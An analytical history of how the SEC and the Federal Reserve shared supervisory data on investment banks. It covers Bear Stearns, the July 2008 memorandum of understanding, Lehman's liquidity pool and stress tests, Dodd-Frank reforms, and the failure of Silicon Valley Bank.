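The most serious objection is that the SEC's figures contained very little warning. If the Fed had received the daily reports from early February, it would have seen the pool grow until the first week of March. The decline before 13 March would have given it perhaps two or three days' warning. The SEC's stress test would not have added to this, since it assumed that repo lenders would keep lending.

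Data on the firm's borrowing would have been more useful. In August 2007 Bear Stearns was borrowing $50 billion to $70 billion overnight, according to Yale New Bagehot. Even the $21 billion liquidity pool of early March would have covered less than half of that. A lender who compared the two figures could have seen months ahead that the firm would not survive a large run, though not when one would begin. The Fed would have had to collect this information and ask what would happen if repo lenders stopped lending, not just obtain the SEC's daily report.

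Acting on the information could also have alarmed investors. When the Fed announced the Term Securities Lending Facility on 11 March, the bank analyst Richard Bove told clients that Bear Stearns's problems might have strongly influenced the decision, and CNBC repeated the idea. The facility was for all primary dealers, but it drew attention to the weakest one. Three days later, many investors took the bridge loan as proof that the firm was finished. A sudden visit by Fed examiners in February might have had the same effect if the news had leaked.

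The Fed could have reduced this risk by examining all five investment banks at once, or by making such examinations routine long before the crisis. It could also have valued collateral and drafted loan documents without telling the market. A few weeks of quiet preparation would probably have produced a better-designed loan and a less hurried sale. The evidence that it would have kept Bear Stearns independent is much weaker, because either the firm would have had to change its funding or the Fed would have had to lend to dealers before it thought the emergency justified it.

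### Records that could settle the question

Much of the disagreement is about facts that documents from early 2008 could establish.

- **Bear Stearns's daily funding reports and JPMorgan's clearing records for February and March.** These could show when repo lenders began to leave or shorten their loans. If many did so in February, the Fed could have had weeks of warning. If nearly all left on 12 and 13 March, no reporting system would have given it more than a day or two.
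- **Emails and notes of calls between the SEC and the New York Fed from August 2007.** If the SEC was already sharing the pool figures, the Fed had much of the information it later said it lacked. The notes of their meeting on Wednesday 12 March would be especially useful, because the pool was then well below its peak.
- **The Fed's internal papers on lending to investment banks before 11 March.** These could show whether officials held back because they did not know how the firms were funded or because they objected to such lending in principle.
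- **The New York Fed's overnight analysis and the bridge loan documents.** These could show what officials believed about solvency and how long they meant to lend. Yale New Bagehot's parent program at Yale requested the loan documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the New York Fed declined to release them.
- **The files of the other possible buyers.** If they withdrew because they had only two days to examine the firm, an earlier warning could have produced a competing offer. If they withdrew because of the mortgages, more time might only have confirmed their doubts.

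## What the July 2008 memorandum promised

On 17 March 2008 the Fed began lending to investment banks whose parent companies the SEC supervised. New York Fed examiners worked inside the firms, but only at the SEC's invitation. On 7 July Christopher Cox and Ben Bernanke signed a ten-page memorandum of understanding on what the two agencies would share. According to the Federal Reserve (2008), the memorandum formalized cooperation that had grown since the Fed began lending to primary dealers. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy 70 days after the signing, and the SEC ended the CSE program 11 days later.

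### The negotiations

The talks took months, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight, and the Treasury took part. Hamilton (2008), a legal blogger, wrote on 19 June that the Treasury was working with both agencies to decide what role the Fed should play now that it lent to investment banks. He wrote that the Fed needed information and access to assess its potential borrowers.

Cox had mixed feelings about the Fed's new role. In a speech the same day, he warned that indefinite Fed support for investment banks, and the regulation that would come with it, might discourage useful risk-taking (SEC, 2008). Four days later, he told his staff in an email to avoid "turf wars" with other regulators and called it inconceivable that an overhaul by Congress would fail to strengthen the SEC, Westbrook and Torres (2008) reported for Bloomberg. The SEC's figures on the parent companies were one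 of the few things it had that the Fed needed, and David Becker, a former SEC general counsel, told Bloomberg that a change in who held information could shift influence among regulators.

On 25 June the Fed's policy committee had supervision of investment banks on its agenda. Bernanke and Cox met at the Fed on 27 June to settle the details. Two unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the SEC would provide the firms' trading positions, capital and leverage, and that the Fed would provide repo data from the clearing banks. This exchange would have let either agency compare a firm's liquidity with what it owed overnight.

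The SEC and Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Understanding* mentions capital, but not trading positions, leverage or repo. The officials may have been describing what the agencies meant to exchange rather than the wording of the draft. After the signing, A-Team Insight still reported that the Fed would be able to see trading positions and leverage.

### The senators' objection

Christopher Dodd and Richard Shelby, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, tried to stop the agreement while Bernanke and Cox were meeting. In *Letter from Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2008), they pointed out that Congress had authorized neither permanent Fed lending to investment banks nor the CSE program. They accepted that the Fed's emergency lending made some oversight temporarily necessary, but asked the agencies not to implement the memorandum until the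 senators could judge whether it was in the national interest.

Cox replied that the memorandum would create no new legal authorities or responsibilities and would only help with day-to-day cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators seek to curb Fed, SEC aspirations* (2008). He and Bernanke signed it ten days after the letter. Dodd accepted the result the same day, noting in the Senate Banking Committee's *Dodd Statement on SEC-Fed Memorandum of Understanding* (2008) that neither agency gained any authority and that broader reform was still up to Congress.

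The letter's complaint about legal powers was weak because the agreement granted none. The concern about precedent was more serious. Officials had told Bloomberg that the information sharing would continue even if the Fed stopped lending to the firms. Peter Wallison, a former Treasury general counsel, argued that the Fed had no reason to follow investment banks unless it meant to lend to them in normal times too, and that if it did, market discipline would essentially disappear.

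Wallison overlooks the possibility of another emergency. The Fed had lent to Bear Stearns without planning to, and it would have needed the same information even if it hoped never to lend again. But he was right that creditors might take permanent monitoring as a sign of permanent support.

Dodd's statement suggests that the agreement's modest legal effect made it easier for him to accept. A more binding agreement between the agencies might have had to wait for Congress, which had only just begun to consider reform.

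### The text and a firmer alternative

The table compares the main provisions with an illustrative set of stronger ones.

| Subject | 2008 memorandum | A stronger clause |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Broad categories, such as "capital, liquidity and funding resources" | The parent's liquidity pool, repo by lender and maturity, usable credit lines, and cash that customers could withdraw |
| Frequency | For staff to settle later | Every business day, by a fixed hour |
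| Delivery | To the extent the other agency asks | Automatic |
| Warning | Each agency "will endeavor to inform" the other | A call the same day if the pool falls by a set amount |
| Missing data | No duty to create any | A duty to collect the listed figures |
| Disclosure in an emergency | Written notice and time to object | Immediate disclosure to the Treasury, with notice at the same time |

### No binding obligation

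Paragraph 1 describes the memorandum as a statement of intent, and paragraph 2 rules out any legally binding obligation. The agencies could therefore act without legislation, and an investment bank could not use the memorandum to challenge a request for its data.

The memorandum's lack of detail probably mattered more than its lack of legal force. Federal agencies rarely take each other to court, so even a binding promise to "collaborate, cooperate and share information" would have been hard to enforce. A specific promise, such as one by the SEC to send a report by 9 a.m., is easier to enforce informally because the Fed's chairman can call the SEC's chairman if the report is late. With only a general promise to cooperate, the two may not agree that anything has gone wrong.

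In Paragraph 1, each agency acknowledged that the other needed the information and had a supervisory interest in it. SEC staff could therefore no longer easily argue that a parent company's funding did not concern the Fed.

Either agency could end the arrangement on 30 days' notice. The SEC's data also depended on the investment banks' voluntary participation in the CSE program. The memorandum covered the parent of a primary dealer that was outside the program, but if a firm left the program, the SEC would have had to rely on its narrower power to collect information about broker-dealers' affiliates, and it had used that power poorly.

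### Data on request

In paragraph 11, the SEC promised to give the Fed information and analysis on the investment banks' capital, liquidity, funding and risk controls "on an ongoing basis to the extent requested." It made the same promise for primary dealers and their parent companies in paragraph 14. In return, under paragraph 12, the Fed would share findings from its own assessments of the investment banks and information on the markets, "in particular securities financing markets." Repo is the largest part of those markets, so the Fed could have sent the SEC the clearing banks' records under this paragraph, but it could also have met a request with a general account of market conditions.

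Sharing information on request spares both agencies from producing reports that nobody reads, but the agency that knows less has to think of the right question. For example, the Fed could have asked about cancellations of Bear Stearns's "evergreen" loans, which had long notice periods, only if it knew that the firm had them.

Working out what to ask for was less of a problem in July than it would have been in March, because New York Fed examiners were now in the firms and could find out. But they were there because of a lending program that the Fed had set up to run for at least six months, and the memorandum was supposed to outlast the program.

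Paragraph 5 says that neither agency has to "create or maintain any information." This provision kept each agency from assigning work to the other's staff. It also meant that the Fed could not have objected under the memorandum if the SEC had dropped the daily funding reports it began collecting after the rescue.

Paragraph 16 left the practical details to the agencies' staffs, who would "periodically confer" about which reports to share, how often, and with whom. Keeping these details out of a document that two chairmen had to sign was sensible, because the list of useful reports would change. But the paragraph set no deadline, so the staffs could still have been talking when Lehman Brothers failed without either agency violating the memorandum. If they had agreed on daily delivery within a week, the memorandum could have worked as well as a more detailed one.

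### Warnings and meetings

Paragraph 10 committed the agencies to "endeavor to meet at least quarterly" to discuss the firms' finances. InvestmentNews' *SEC, Fed agree to share information* went further and reported that the meetings would take place. Even on that reading, the agencies could have complied by first meeting at the end of September, two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy. Quarterly meetings are useful for comparing the firms' risk controls but far too slow for tracking liquidity, since Bear Stearns lost more than $10 billion of its liquidity pool in one day.

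The agencies relied on paragraph 8 for anything urgent. Each would try to inform the other of issues that might affect its interests, in advance where feasible, "to the extent practicable and as appropriate in the particular circumstances." The agency that had the information decided what counted as an issue and when it was appropriate to mention it. An SEC official who thought a firm would probably recover could wait another day without breaching the paragraph.

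The agencies used firmer language about money laundering. Under paragraph 21, an agency that found a significant breach of the money laundering rules at a firm the other supervised "will promptly notify" the other. The difference may be because a breach of a rule is easier to define than a loss of confidence, though the agencies could have set a numerical threshold for liquidity warnings.

The SEC already had a model for this in the early warning notices that firms had to file if their capital ratio fell, or was likely to fall, below the minimum. The SEC Office of Inspector General knew of one such case and thought the SEC's staff had handled it reasonably. The memorandum could have required the SEC to forward these notices to the Fed on the day they arrived, which would have taken almost no effort. The notices would not have helped with Bear Stearns, whose capital ratio was 13.5 percent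 two weeks before the rescue, so the agencies also needed a trigger based on liquidity.

Suppose the SEC had to call the Fed whenever a parent company's liquidity pool fell a quarter below its highest level of the previous two weeks. Bear Stearns had $21 billion on 6 March, so the trigger would have been $15.75 billion. The pool was about $18 billion at the start of the following week and $12.4 billion at the start of Thursday 13 March, so the SEC would have had to call by Wednesday night. If the trigger had been the SEC's $5 billion minimum for the firm, the SEC would not have had to call until Thursday.

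The rule would also have produced a call in late January, after the firm's mistaken $3 billion payment. There was no run at the time, but the Fed would have learned how poorly the firm controlled its cash.

One extra day in March would have helped little, particularly since the two agencies met that Wednesday to discuss the firm anyway. A trigger based on the ratio of overnight borrowing to the pool could have worked months earlier, but the agencies would have had to agree in advance on how much overnight debt was too much.

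### Joint work on liquidity

Paragraph 17 has the widest scope. In it, the agencies agreed to work together to collect information about the firms' capital, liquidity and funding, set expectations or rules, and monitor whether the firms complied. A closing clause preserved each agency's independence.

American Banker's *Fed-SEC Memo Vague on Sharing Oversight Power* said it was unclear what the duty to "collaborate and cooperate" meant, or whether it shifted power toward the Fed. Two former Fed lawyers gave the paper different answers. Oliver Ireland pointed out that the Fed had no vote and said he would have expected the agencies to coordinate anyway. Gil Schwartz thought the paragraph effectively gave the Fed a supervisory role, because the SEC could set the requirements but the Fed had the money.

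Schwartz's reading fits the events of that spring better. The firms had accepted the two agencies' joint liquidity scenarios before the memorandum existed, while they could borrow from the Fed. Ireland's point would matter more if the agencies disagreed. If the Fed had wanted a larger liquidity pool at one firm and the SEC had thought the existing one adequate, the memorandum offered no way to settle the dispute. The agencies could have added a procedure for this, such as sending unresolved questions to the two chairmen within a few days.

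Charles Horn, a former SEC lawyer, told American Banker that the memorandum also did not discuss whether the Fed intended to keep supporting investment banks. The SEC therefore still did not know what to assume about Fed lending in its stress test.

At the policy committee's June meeting, Timothy Geithner said that investors inferred from the Fed's lending programs a degree of protection that the Fed probably had "no desire, will, or ability" to provide, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript (2008). The Fed had a reason not to say this publicly in July, because doing so could have started another run. A confidential annex on the collateral the Fed expected to accept, and on what terms, would have given the SEC better guidance with less risk, though a leak would have been damaging.

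### Confidentiality

In paragraphs 25 to 30, the most detailed part of the agreement on information sharing, the agencies promised not to disclose each other's non-public information to outsiders, to report any subpoena or freedom of information request for it, and to preserve any legal privilege. The SEC could therefore share a firm's liquidity figures without making it easier for the press or a litigant to obtain them. This also protected the firms, since news that a firm's liquidity was shrinking could itself cause a run.

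The agencies also limited the use of shared information in enforcement cases. The SEC sues firms as well as supervising them, and a treasurer who expects his answers to be used in an SEC lawsuit will be less frank with a Fed examiner. Neither agency could use the other's analysis or findings in an enforcement case without written consent. Each could use some of the other's underlying data but needed consent to disclose it. The agencies also said they would continue to try supervisory remedies first for problems found through supervision, and turn to enforcement only if those failed.

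These rules made it safer to share information but did not oblige anyone to do so. They could also have delayed a rescue, because the Fed had to give the SEC written notice and a reasonable time to object before passing the SEC's figures to a third party. The memorandum made no exception for the Treasury, the UK's Financial Services Authority, which supervised the firms' London broker-dealers, or a possible buyer. SEC officials could have waived the delay in minutes if they were on the same call, as they were on the night of 13 March. An emergency clause would have let the Fed share the figures without having to reach them first.

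### Judgments at the time

Opinion was already divided before the signing. A week earlier, the InvestmentNews editorial *The Fed and the SEC* (2008) welcomed the talks and said it was "about time." The financial blog Naked Capitalism dismissed the agencies' work as window dressing in *Senate Banking Committee Finally Sends Warning Shot Across Treasury's, Fed's, and SEC's* (2008). The day after signing the memorandum, Bernanke said that the cooperation was meant for the near term and that legislation might be needed later, according to Wrightson's *Fed-SEC Memorandum of Understanding* (2008).

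The SEC Office of Inspector General called the memorandum "a positive step" in its September audit and recommended that the SEC keep looking for ways to share more with the Fed. The office thought better communication would also spare the firms from preparing the same information twice. The auditors approved of the memorandum in principle but did not examine what the agencies had exchanged since July.

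They also reported a complaint from an employee of one of the supervised firms that the SEC seemed to worry only about customers' assets when a broker-dealer failed, and the Fed only about depositors when a bank failed. Neither agency, the employee said, appeared to look at how trouble at one kind of firm would spread to the other. The complaint is unfair to the Fed after March, when it lent to Bear Stearns because it feared such a spread. But if neither agency was responsible for looking for this danger, both could still have missed it even if the SEC had sent the Fed every figure it had.

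The SEC's main promise, in paragraph 11, applied only to parent companies that the SEC supervised, and it lapsed in practice when the CSE program ended. For firms that became bank holding companies, as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley did, the Fed would instead supply data at the SEC's request under paragraph 13.

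## Two later tests: Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

After the Bear Stearns rescue, the New York Fed put two people in each of the four remaining investment banks for the first time. By the summer of 2008 it knew far more about Lehman Brothers than it had known about Bear Stearns, but Lehman still failed. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023 even though the Fed both supervised it and lent to it. The two cases help show how much a central bank gains from having the data.

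### Fed staff inside Lehman

The New York Fed sent staff to Lehman to monitor it as a lender, not as a supervisor. The Fed's vice chairman, Donald Kohn, told Congress they were there because the Fed wanted to be sure of repayment and wanted the firms to keep improving their own liquidity instead of depending on Fed credit, according to *Too Big to Fail* (2010) by Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel.

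The monitors wrote a daily report on Lehman's liquidity pool, its secured and unsecured borrowing, the credit it used during the day and the demands of its clearing banks. The SEC also had a team at the firm, and Lehman sent both agencies the same daily liquidity summary. The fullest account of what the agencies did with the summary is *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), by the lawyer whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the failure.

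### Stress tests modelled on Bear Stearns

The SEC let the New York Fed design tougher liquidity tests. The first two scenarios, in May 2008, were called "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light". Lehman failed both, falling $84 billion short in the first and $15 billion short in the second.

No investment bank could have found $84 billion quickly, so the result was of little use as a target. On 20 May the SEC and the New York Fed asked the firms to prepare for a severe but milder event. Their *Joint Request from SEC and FRBNY* (2008) required the firms to assume that they could not use the Fed's new lending facilities. The New York Fed's *Liquidity Stress Analysis* lists the June test's assumptions.

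| Source of funding | Share lost in the test |
|---|---|
| Unsecured borrowing | 100 percent |
| Repo against securities the Fed accepts in its ordinary market operations | 0 |
| Repo against other liquid bonds | 20 percent |
| Repo against less liquid bonds | 50 percent |
| Repo against illiquid bonds | 100 percent |
| Repo against liquid shares | 20 percent |
| Repo against less liquid shares | 50 percent |
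| Cash that customers could withdraw | 50 percent |

Unlike the SEC's one-year test, the June test allowed for lost repo funding. But it still assumed that no lender would refuse the best collateral, and according to Cox, Bear Stearns's lenders were refusing it by 13 March. A firm could therefore have passed the June test and still failed as Bear Stearns did.

Lehman failed the test. Another copy of the analysis, the New York Fed's *Primary Dealer Monitoring Liquidity Stress Analysis* (2008), shows that Lehman would have needed $66 billion and had $51 billion, or 78 percent of the requirement. The loss of repo alone would have used up 62 percent of its cash. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Merrill Lynch also failed, with the same percentage as Lehman, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley appeared relatively sound.

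The New York Fed attributed Lehman's result to the firm selling a lot of overnight commercial paper and using overnight repo to finance assets that were hard to sell. Excluding repo on the best collateral, only 43 percent of Lehman's secured borrowing had more than 14 days to run. The New York Fed concluded that Lehman should borrow for longer, sell assets or hold more cash to improve its position by $15 billion.

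Lehman ran its own version and told the agencies on 2 July that it would survive with $13.1 billion to spare. It said in its presentation that it placed its repo with lenders who knew the firm and its assets well, and that it borrowed more than it needed as a cushion. Relying on lenders who know the firm well is a weak defense, because they may be the first to notice that it is in trouble.

Some of the improvement was real. When Lehman Brothers later compared its scenarios, it attributed a $19 billion gain mainly to a larger starting pool, which added $7 billion, and to a smaller, less risky repo book with more protection against lost funding. By the end of July its starting pool was $11 billion smaller than in the June scenario, but Lehman expected to finish in about the same position because it had less repo and short-term commercial paper to replace.

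Bernanke (2010), in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers*, told Congress that the Fed and the SEC jointly presented the test results and strongly urged Lehman's managers to correct the deficiencies. Baxter added that Lehman improved its liquidity in response. Valukas, the examiner, found no sign that any agency had required Lehman to do anything. All three statements can be true if Lehman took some of the advice and nobody set a deadline for the rest.

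### What was in the liquidity pool

The tests depended on the size of Lehman's liquidity pool. On 9 June the firm announced that the pool stood at $45 billion, its largest ever, and on 10 September it reported about $41 billion. In an internal document, Lehman sorted the pool's assets by how easily it could turn them into cash. Valukas (2010) gave Congress the figures in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*.

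| Date | Assets Lehman could readily turn into cash, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2008 | 24.7 |
| 10 September | 9.4 |
| 11 September | 7.0 |
| 12 September | 1.4 |

On 9 September, Lehman counted $40.6 billion in its liquidity pool. About $15 billion of that was collateral at the banks that cleared its trades, and another $0.9 billion was only moderately easy to sell.

The collateral had built up over the summer because, after Bear Stearns, the clearing banks wanted more protection for their daytime loans. In June Citigroup asked Lehman for a $2 billion "comfort deposit". Later that month Lehman posted $5 billion of collateral to JPMorgan, and after 8 September it posted over $9 billion more. Lehman could legally withdraw the Citigroup deposit, but doing so would have disrupted the business it ran through Citigroup.

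Lehman had an argument for counting these assets. A Lehman lawyer recalled an instruction that an August agreement should limit JPMorgan's claim on the collateral to the daytime, so that Lehman could describe it as free overnight. Arthur Angulo, a New York Fed official, saw some logic in this. If repo lenders stopped lending at the end of the day, JPMorgan would no longer have to finance Lehman the next morning, and Lehman could borrow against the released collateral to replace the lost repo.

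But the assets would help only in that event. Lehman could not also use them to repay commercial paper or pay out customers' cash while it still needed its clearing banks. Angulo told Valukas that turning the collateral into cash for any other purpose would have been very difficult.

No regulation defined a liquidity pool precisely enough to settle the question. SEC staff's standard was that the parent should be able to turn the pool's assets into cash within about 24 hours. Matthew Eichner, a senior official in the CSE program, recalled telling Lehman about this standard, but Lehman used five days. The SEC had planned to check samples of each firm's assets, but Eichner said the samples were too small to be statistically significant and the Bear Stearns crisis interrupted the work.

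The agencies had at least one outside warning. Frontline's *From Bear to Lehman* (2012), citing the Financial Times, reports that Merrill Lynch officials said they had told both agencies after Lehman's first-quarter results in March that Lehman was probably overstating its liquidity. Merrill was a competitor with its own reasons to complain, but the complaint was specific and the agencies had staff on site who could have checked it.

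### What each agency kept to itself

Both agencies eventually found holes in the pool. They found different ones, at different times.

| Fact | SEC | New York Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman counted the $2 billion Citigroup deposit in its pool | Knew in June | Learned in late August |
| Lehman had pledged $5 billion to JPMorgan | Heard in late August that JPMorgan wanted it | Knew by July |
| Lehman counted nearly all of that $5 billion in its pool | Learned on 12 September | Realized by 20 August |
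| New agreements of 26 August and 9 September gave clearing banks stronger rights over collateral | Did not know | Knew |

On 20 August Jan Voigts, one of the New York Fed's monitors, told his superiors, including Geithner, about the clearing banks' demands. Angulo replied that Lehman seemed to have $7 billion less available than it reported. Voigts noticed that the pool had hardly changed despite the pledges, and wanted to look more closely at how Lehman moved money between its companies. He later told Valukas that the New York Fed never fully understood those transfers.

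The New York Fed subtracted the pledged assets in its own calculations. The SEC had been subtracting the Citigroup deposit since June, and neither agency told the other. When SEC staff asked Lehman about JPMorgan's $5 billion request in August, the firm's treasurer, Paolo Tonucci, told them it would not affect the pool. He told the New York Fed the same about the clearing banks' requirements in general. His answer accurately described how Lehman calculated its pool, but it did not mean the assets were available.

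Valukas told Congress that, as of 20 August, the government collectively knew that at least $7 billion of the pool was not liquid. The emails in his report suggest that the New York Fed already knew this by itself, since Angulo's $7 billion included both the Citigroup and the JPMorgan assets. It did not tell the SEC, which it regarded as the agency responsible for Lehman's reporting.

Officials gave several reasons for not sharing information. New York Fed witnesses said they saw no duty to volunteer it, partly because the SEC did not always share its own. The New York Fed had asked for two SEC reviews comparing the investment banks' liquidity and commercial property holdings, and the SEC refused. The SEC said both were still drafts when Lehman failed. Cox told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the Fed had been reluctant to share because firms might become less open if they feared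 SEC enforcement.

Bernanke described cooperation as generally quite good, and some evidence supports this. The agencies ran the stress tests together, and their staff exchanged emails. On 12 September Michael Hsu of the SEC wrote to a New York Fed colleague that clearing banks had locked up almost all of Lehman's pool, and called it "a really big problem". He sent this warning 23 days after Angulo's calculation, when the New York Fed already knew about much of the problem.

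The July memorandum had promised information on request, and the New York Fed gave the SEC what it specifically asked for. The SEC never asked whether Lehman had other deposits like Citigroup's. It would not have needed to ask if the New York Fed had been required to report any pledge of assets in the pool. The SEC's refusal to hand over the two reviews is harder to reconcile with the memorandum, because the New York Fed had asked for them. Angulo called the agreement "not significant".

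It is less certain that sharing would have changed the outcome. The SEC had known about the Citigroup deposit for nearly three months and had let Lehman keep reporting it. A larger figure might have alarmed its staff, as it did on 12 September, but their record gives little reason to expect they would have ordered a correction in August.

### Whose job it was to act

New York Fed officials told Valukas that Lehman's public figures were the SEC's concern. Geithner described the New York Fed as a "rather late, reluctant creditor" with no power to change Lehman's behavior. Bernanke said the two Fed employees at Lehman had no authority over its disclosures, capital or risk management.

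Cox answered that the SEC's legal authority covered only Lehman's broker-dealer. Valukas rejected this. Lehman had joined the CSE program by giving the SEC written undertakings, and the SEC's rule allowed the agency to impose further conditions if the firm broke those undertakings. The SEC's lawyers acknowledged that its staff had "broad authority" over Lehman.

The SEC had also objected to items in the pool before, including a $1.5 billion bank credit line in 2005 and some commercial paper in late 2007 or early 2008, and Lehman removed both. The SEC could probably have had the Citigroup deposit removed in the same way. It was less clear that the SEC could make Lehman raise capital or sell property, and Bernanke was talking about this larger problem when he said that no agency had enough authority to compel Lehman to operate safely.

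Bernanke told Valukas that the SEC had been "in over [its] head", and Fed staff doubted that their SEC counterparts had the background to judge the data. Cox replied that the Fed and the Treasury would hardly have hired SEC staff away if those people were incompetent. Both agencies nevertheless recognized the problem with the pledged assets once they saw it. Lack of skill may explain why the SEC did not look for more pledges, but it does not explain why the SEC left the pledged assets it knew about in the published figure.

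The best reason for caution in requesting information was that a request could start a run. In August, New York Fed staff wanted to know what would happen to Lehman's derivatives if it failed. Frontline reported that one official wrote that asking for the underlying contracts would be "a huge negative signal". Another wondered whether they would get the answers in time to use them. Geithner later made a similar point about asset sales, which could show that a firm had overvalued its remaining assets.

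These fears justify care about what the market can see, but they do not explain why two agencies with staff at the same firm kept information from each other. An email to the SEC would not have frightened Lehman's lenders. A public correction in late August, revealing that Lehman had pledged $7 billion of its pool, might well have set off the run. Valukas argued that the right time for a correction was June, when the gap was only $2 billion. If Lehman had removed the Citigroup deposit from the pool then, it would have found it hard to count the larger pledges that followed.

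Valukas thought it far from clear that even the most engaged regulator could have saved Lehman, though earlier action would have left more chances for a less abrupt failure.

### What the Fed did with six months' warning

The Fed had more time to plan for Lehman than the one night it had for Bear Stearns, but it used neither of two plans proposed in July. New York Fed analysts proposed lending through the clearing banks during the day and worked out how this would apply to Lehman's repo. William Dudley suggested a company like Maiden Lane to hold $60 billion of Lehman's illiquid assets, with Lehman supplying $5 billion and the Fed financing or guaranteeing the other $55 billion. Geithner wanted more thought about which assets the Fed would take.

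On the weekend of 13 and 14 September, the Fed had a better-prepared version of the Bear Stearns rescue, in which other banks agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's assets. But Barclays, the only remaining buyer, needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's trades, and British authorities would not waive the vote. Baxter said the Fed had no legal power to give an unlimited, unsecured guarantee in place of Barclays's.

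Bernanke thought Lehman was already insolvent by then. He believed a loan would have paid off the creditors who left first without preventing the collapse. Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, disputed the official account. He told Frontline that the government had decided to let Lehman fail for political and financial reasons, as well as because it had no buyer. Whichever account is right, a lack of liquidity data did not stop the rescue.

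After Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy, the New York Fed kept its US broker-dealer running by continuing to lend to it against collateral. The Federal Reserve's *Primary Dealer Credit Facility Collateral Report* put the loan at $28 billion, falling to $19.7 billion on 16 September. The lending gave Barclays time to take over much of the business. Lehman's London broker-dealer had no such loan and went straight into insolvency proceedings, which froze its customers' positions. The Fed had watched Lehman's funding for six months, which probably made it easier to lend to the US broker-dealer on the day it needed the money.

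### The end of the investment banks and the Dodd-Frank Act

Lehman's failure put pressure on Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the last two independent investment banks now that Merrill Lynch was about to join Bank of America. Dudley told the Fed's policy committee on 16 September that investors now saw both firms' debt as much riskier and that both needed larger liquidity buffers, according to a transcript quoted by Crane Data. That day Morgan Stanley's borrowing from the Fed's dealer facility rose from $4 billion to $13 billion.

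On 21 September the Fed's board approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies. This gave the Fed legal authority to supervise both parent companies, ending the arrangement in which it lent to the firms while another agency supervised their parents. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, had proposed the same step for Lehman earlier in the year, but Geithner had thought it "gimmicky" because a new legal status would not supply capital or cash. He was right that it would not have solved Lehman's immediate problem.

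Congress dealt with the wider gap in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a large nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's. The act also set up the Office of Financial Research in the Treasury, which can demand data from financial companies and subpoena those that refuse. The office must use data that regulators already hold where it can.

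The council addresses one complaint from 2008, that nobody was responsible for looking for dangers that spread from one kind of firm to another. With the research office in place, a regulator's refusal to share information need not be final. Neither body can make a supervisor act on what it learns.

The same act narrowed Section 13(3). The Fed can now use it only for programs open to a broad group of borrowers, with the Treasury Secretary's approval, and cannot lend to insolvent firms. Detailed knowledge of a single non-bank is therefore less useful for deciding on an emergency loan than it was in 2008. It matters more for supervising the firm beforehand and for winding it up under the procedure the act created.

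The Fed also introduced a new liquidity report for large banking groups, form FR 2052a. It differs greatly from the FR 2004, the main report the Fed received from Bear Stearns's broker-dealer.

| | FR 2004 in 2007 | FR 2052a |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Broker-dealer and its subsidiaries | The whole group, with separate figures for important companies |
| When borrowing falls due | Three broad classes | Day by day for the first 60 days, then in longer periods |
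| Lenders | No names | Type of lender, but no names |
| Collateral | Some types, without its market value | Detailed types, with its market value |
| Frequency | Weekly | Every business day for the largest groups, monthly for smaller ones |

A supervisor who had received this report from Bear Stearns could have compared the amount of repo due the next morning with the parent's cash. But the report relies on the bank to classify its own assets correctly, and the Lehman case suggests that someone still has to check whether assets listed as free are really available.

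### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco examined both SVB and its parent, so the Fed did not have to bargain with a separate supervisor for data. SVB could also borrow at the discount window. In April 2023 Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a critical account, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*.

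The bank's assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited the money they raised from investors. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money as soon as they doubted the bank. SVB had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise capital.

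The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. The two amounts together were about 85 percent of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of the 10th. By comparison, Bear Stearns had lost just over $10 billion of its liquidity pool on its worst day. Even a daily report could not have given the Fed useful notice of a run this fast, and banks in SVB's size class filed the FR 2052a only once a month.

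SVB was also unprepared to borrow. Unlike Bear Stearns, it had the right to use the discount window, but it had not tested its access in 2022 and lacked the collateral and practical arrangements to raise enough cash there in time. Its supervisor had not made it do this preparatory work.

The Fed had plenty of warning that Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was weak. In late 2021 examiners listed six deficiencies in how it managed liquidity, including its stress tests and emergency plans. SVB later failed its own liquidity stress tests repeatedly, and its managers sometimes switched to milder assumptions. When it collapsed, the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

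Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement on liquidity and other weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Barr partly blamed a change in Fed policy that had led staff to gather more evidence before acting and to be less forceful.

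He also criticized the looser rules that the Fed adopted in 2019 for banks of SVB's size, after Congress changed the law. The new rules exempted SVB from the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress. Barr's staff estimated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. The shortfall might have forced the bank to act sooner. But the ratio is based on far smaller withdrawals than SVB suffered, so meeting it would not have been enough for the bank to survive the run.

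SVB is the strongest evidence in this history that data and legal authority together do not guarantee action. The data was still useful, because examiners found the right weaknesses more than a year before the failure, much earlier than anyone at the Fed had reason to worry about Bear Stearns's cash. But they failed to turn their findings into a deadline the bank had to meet.

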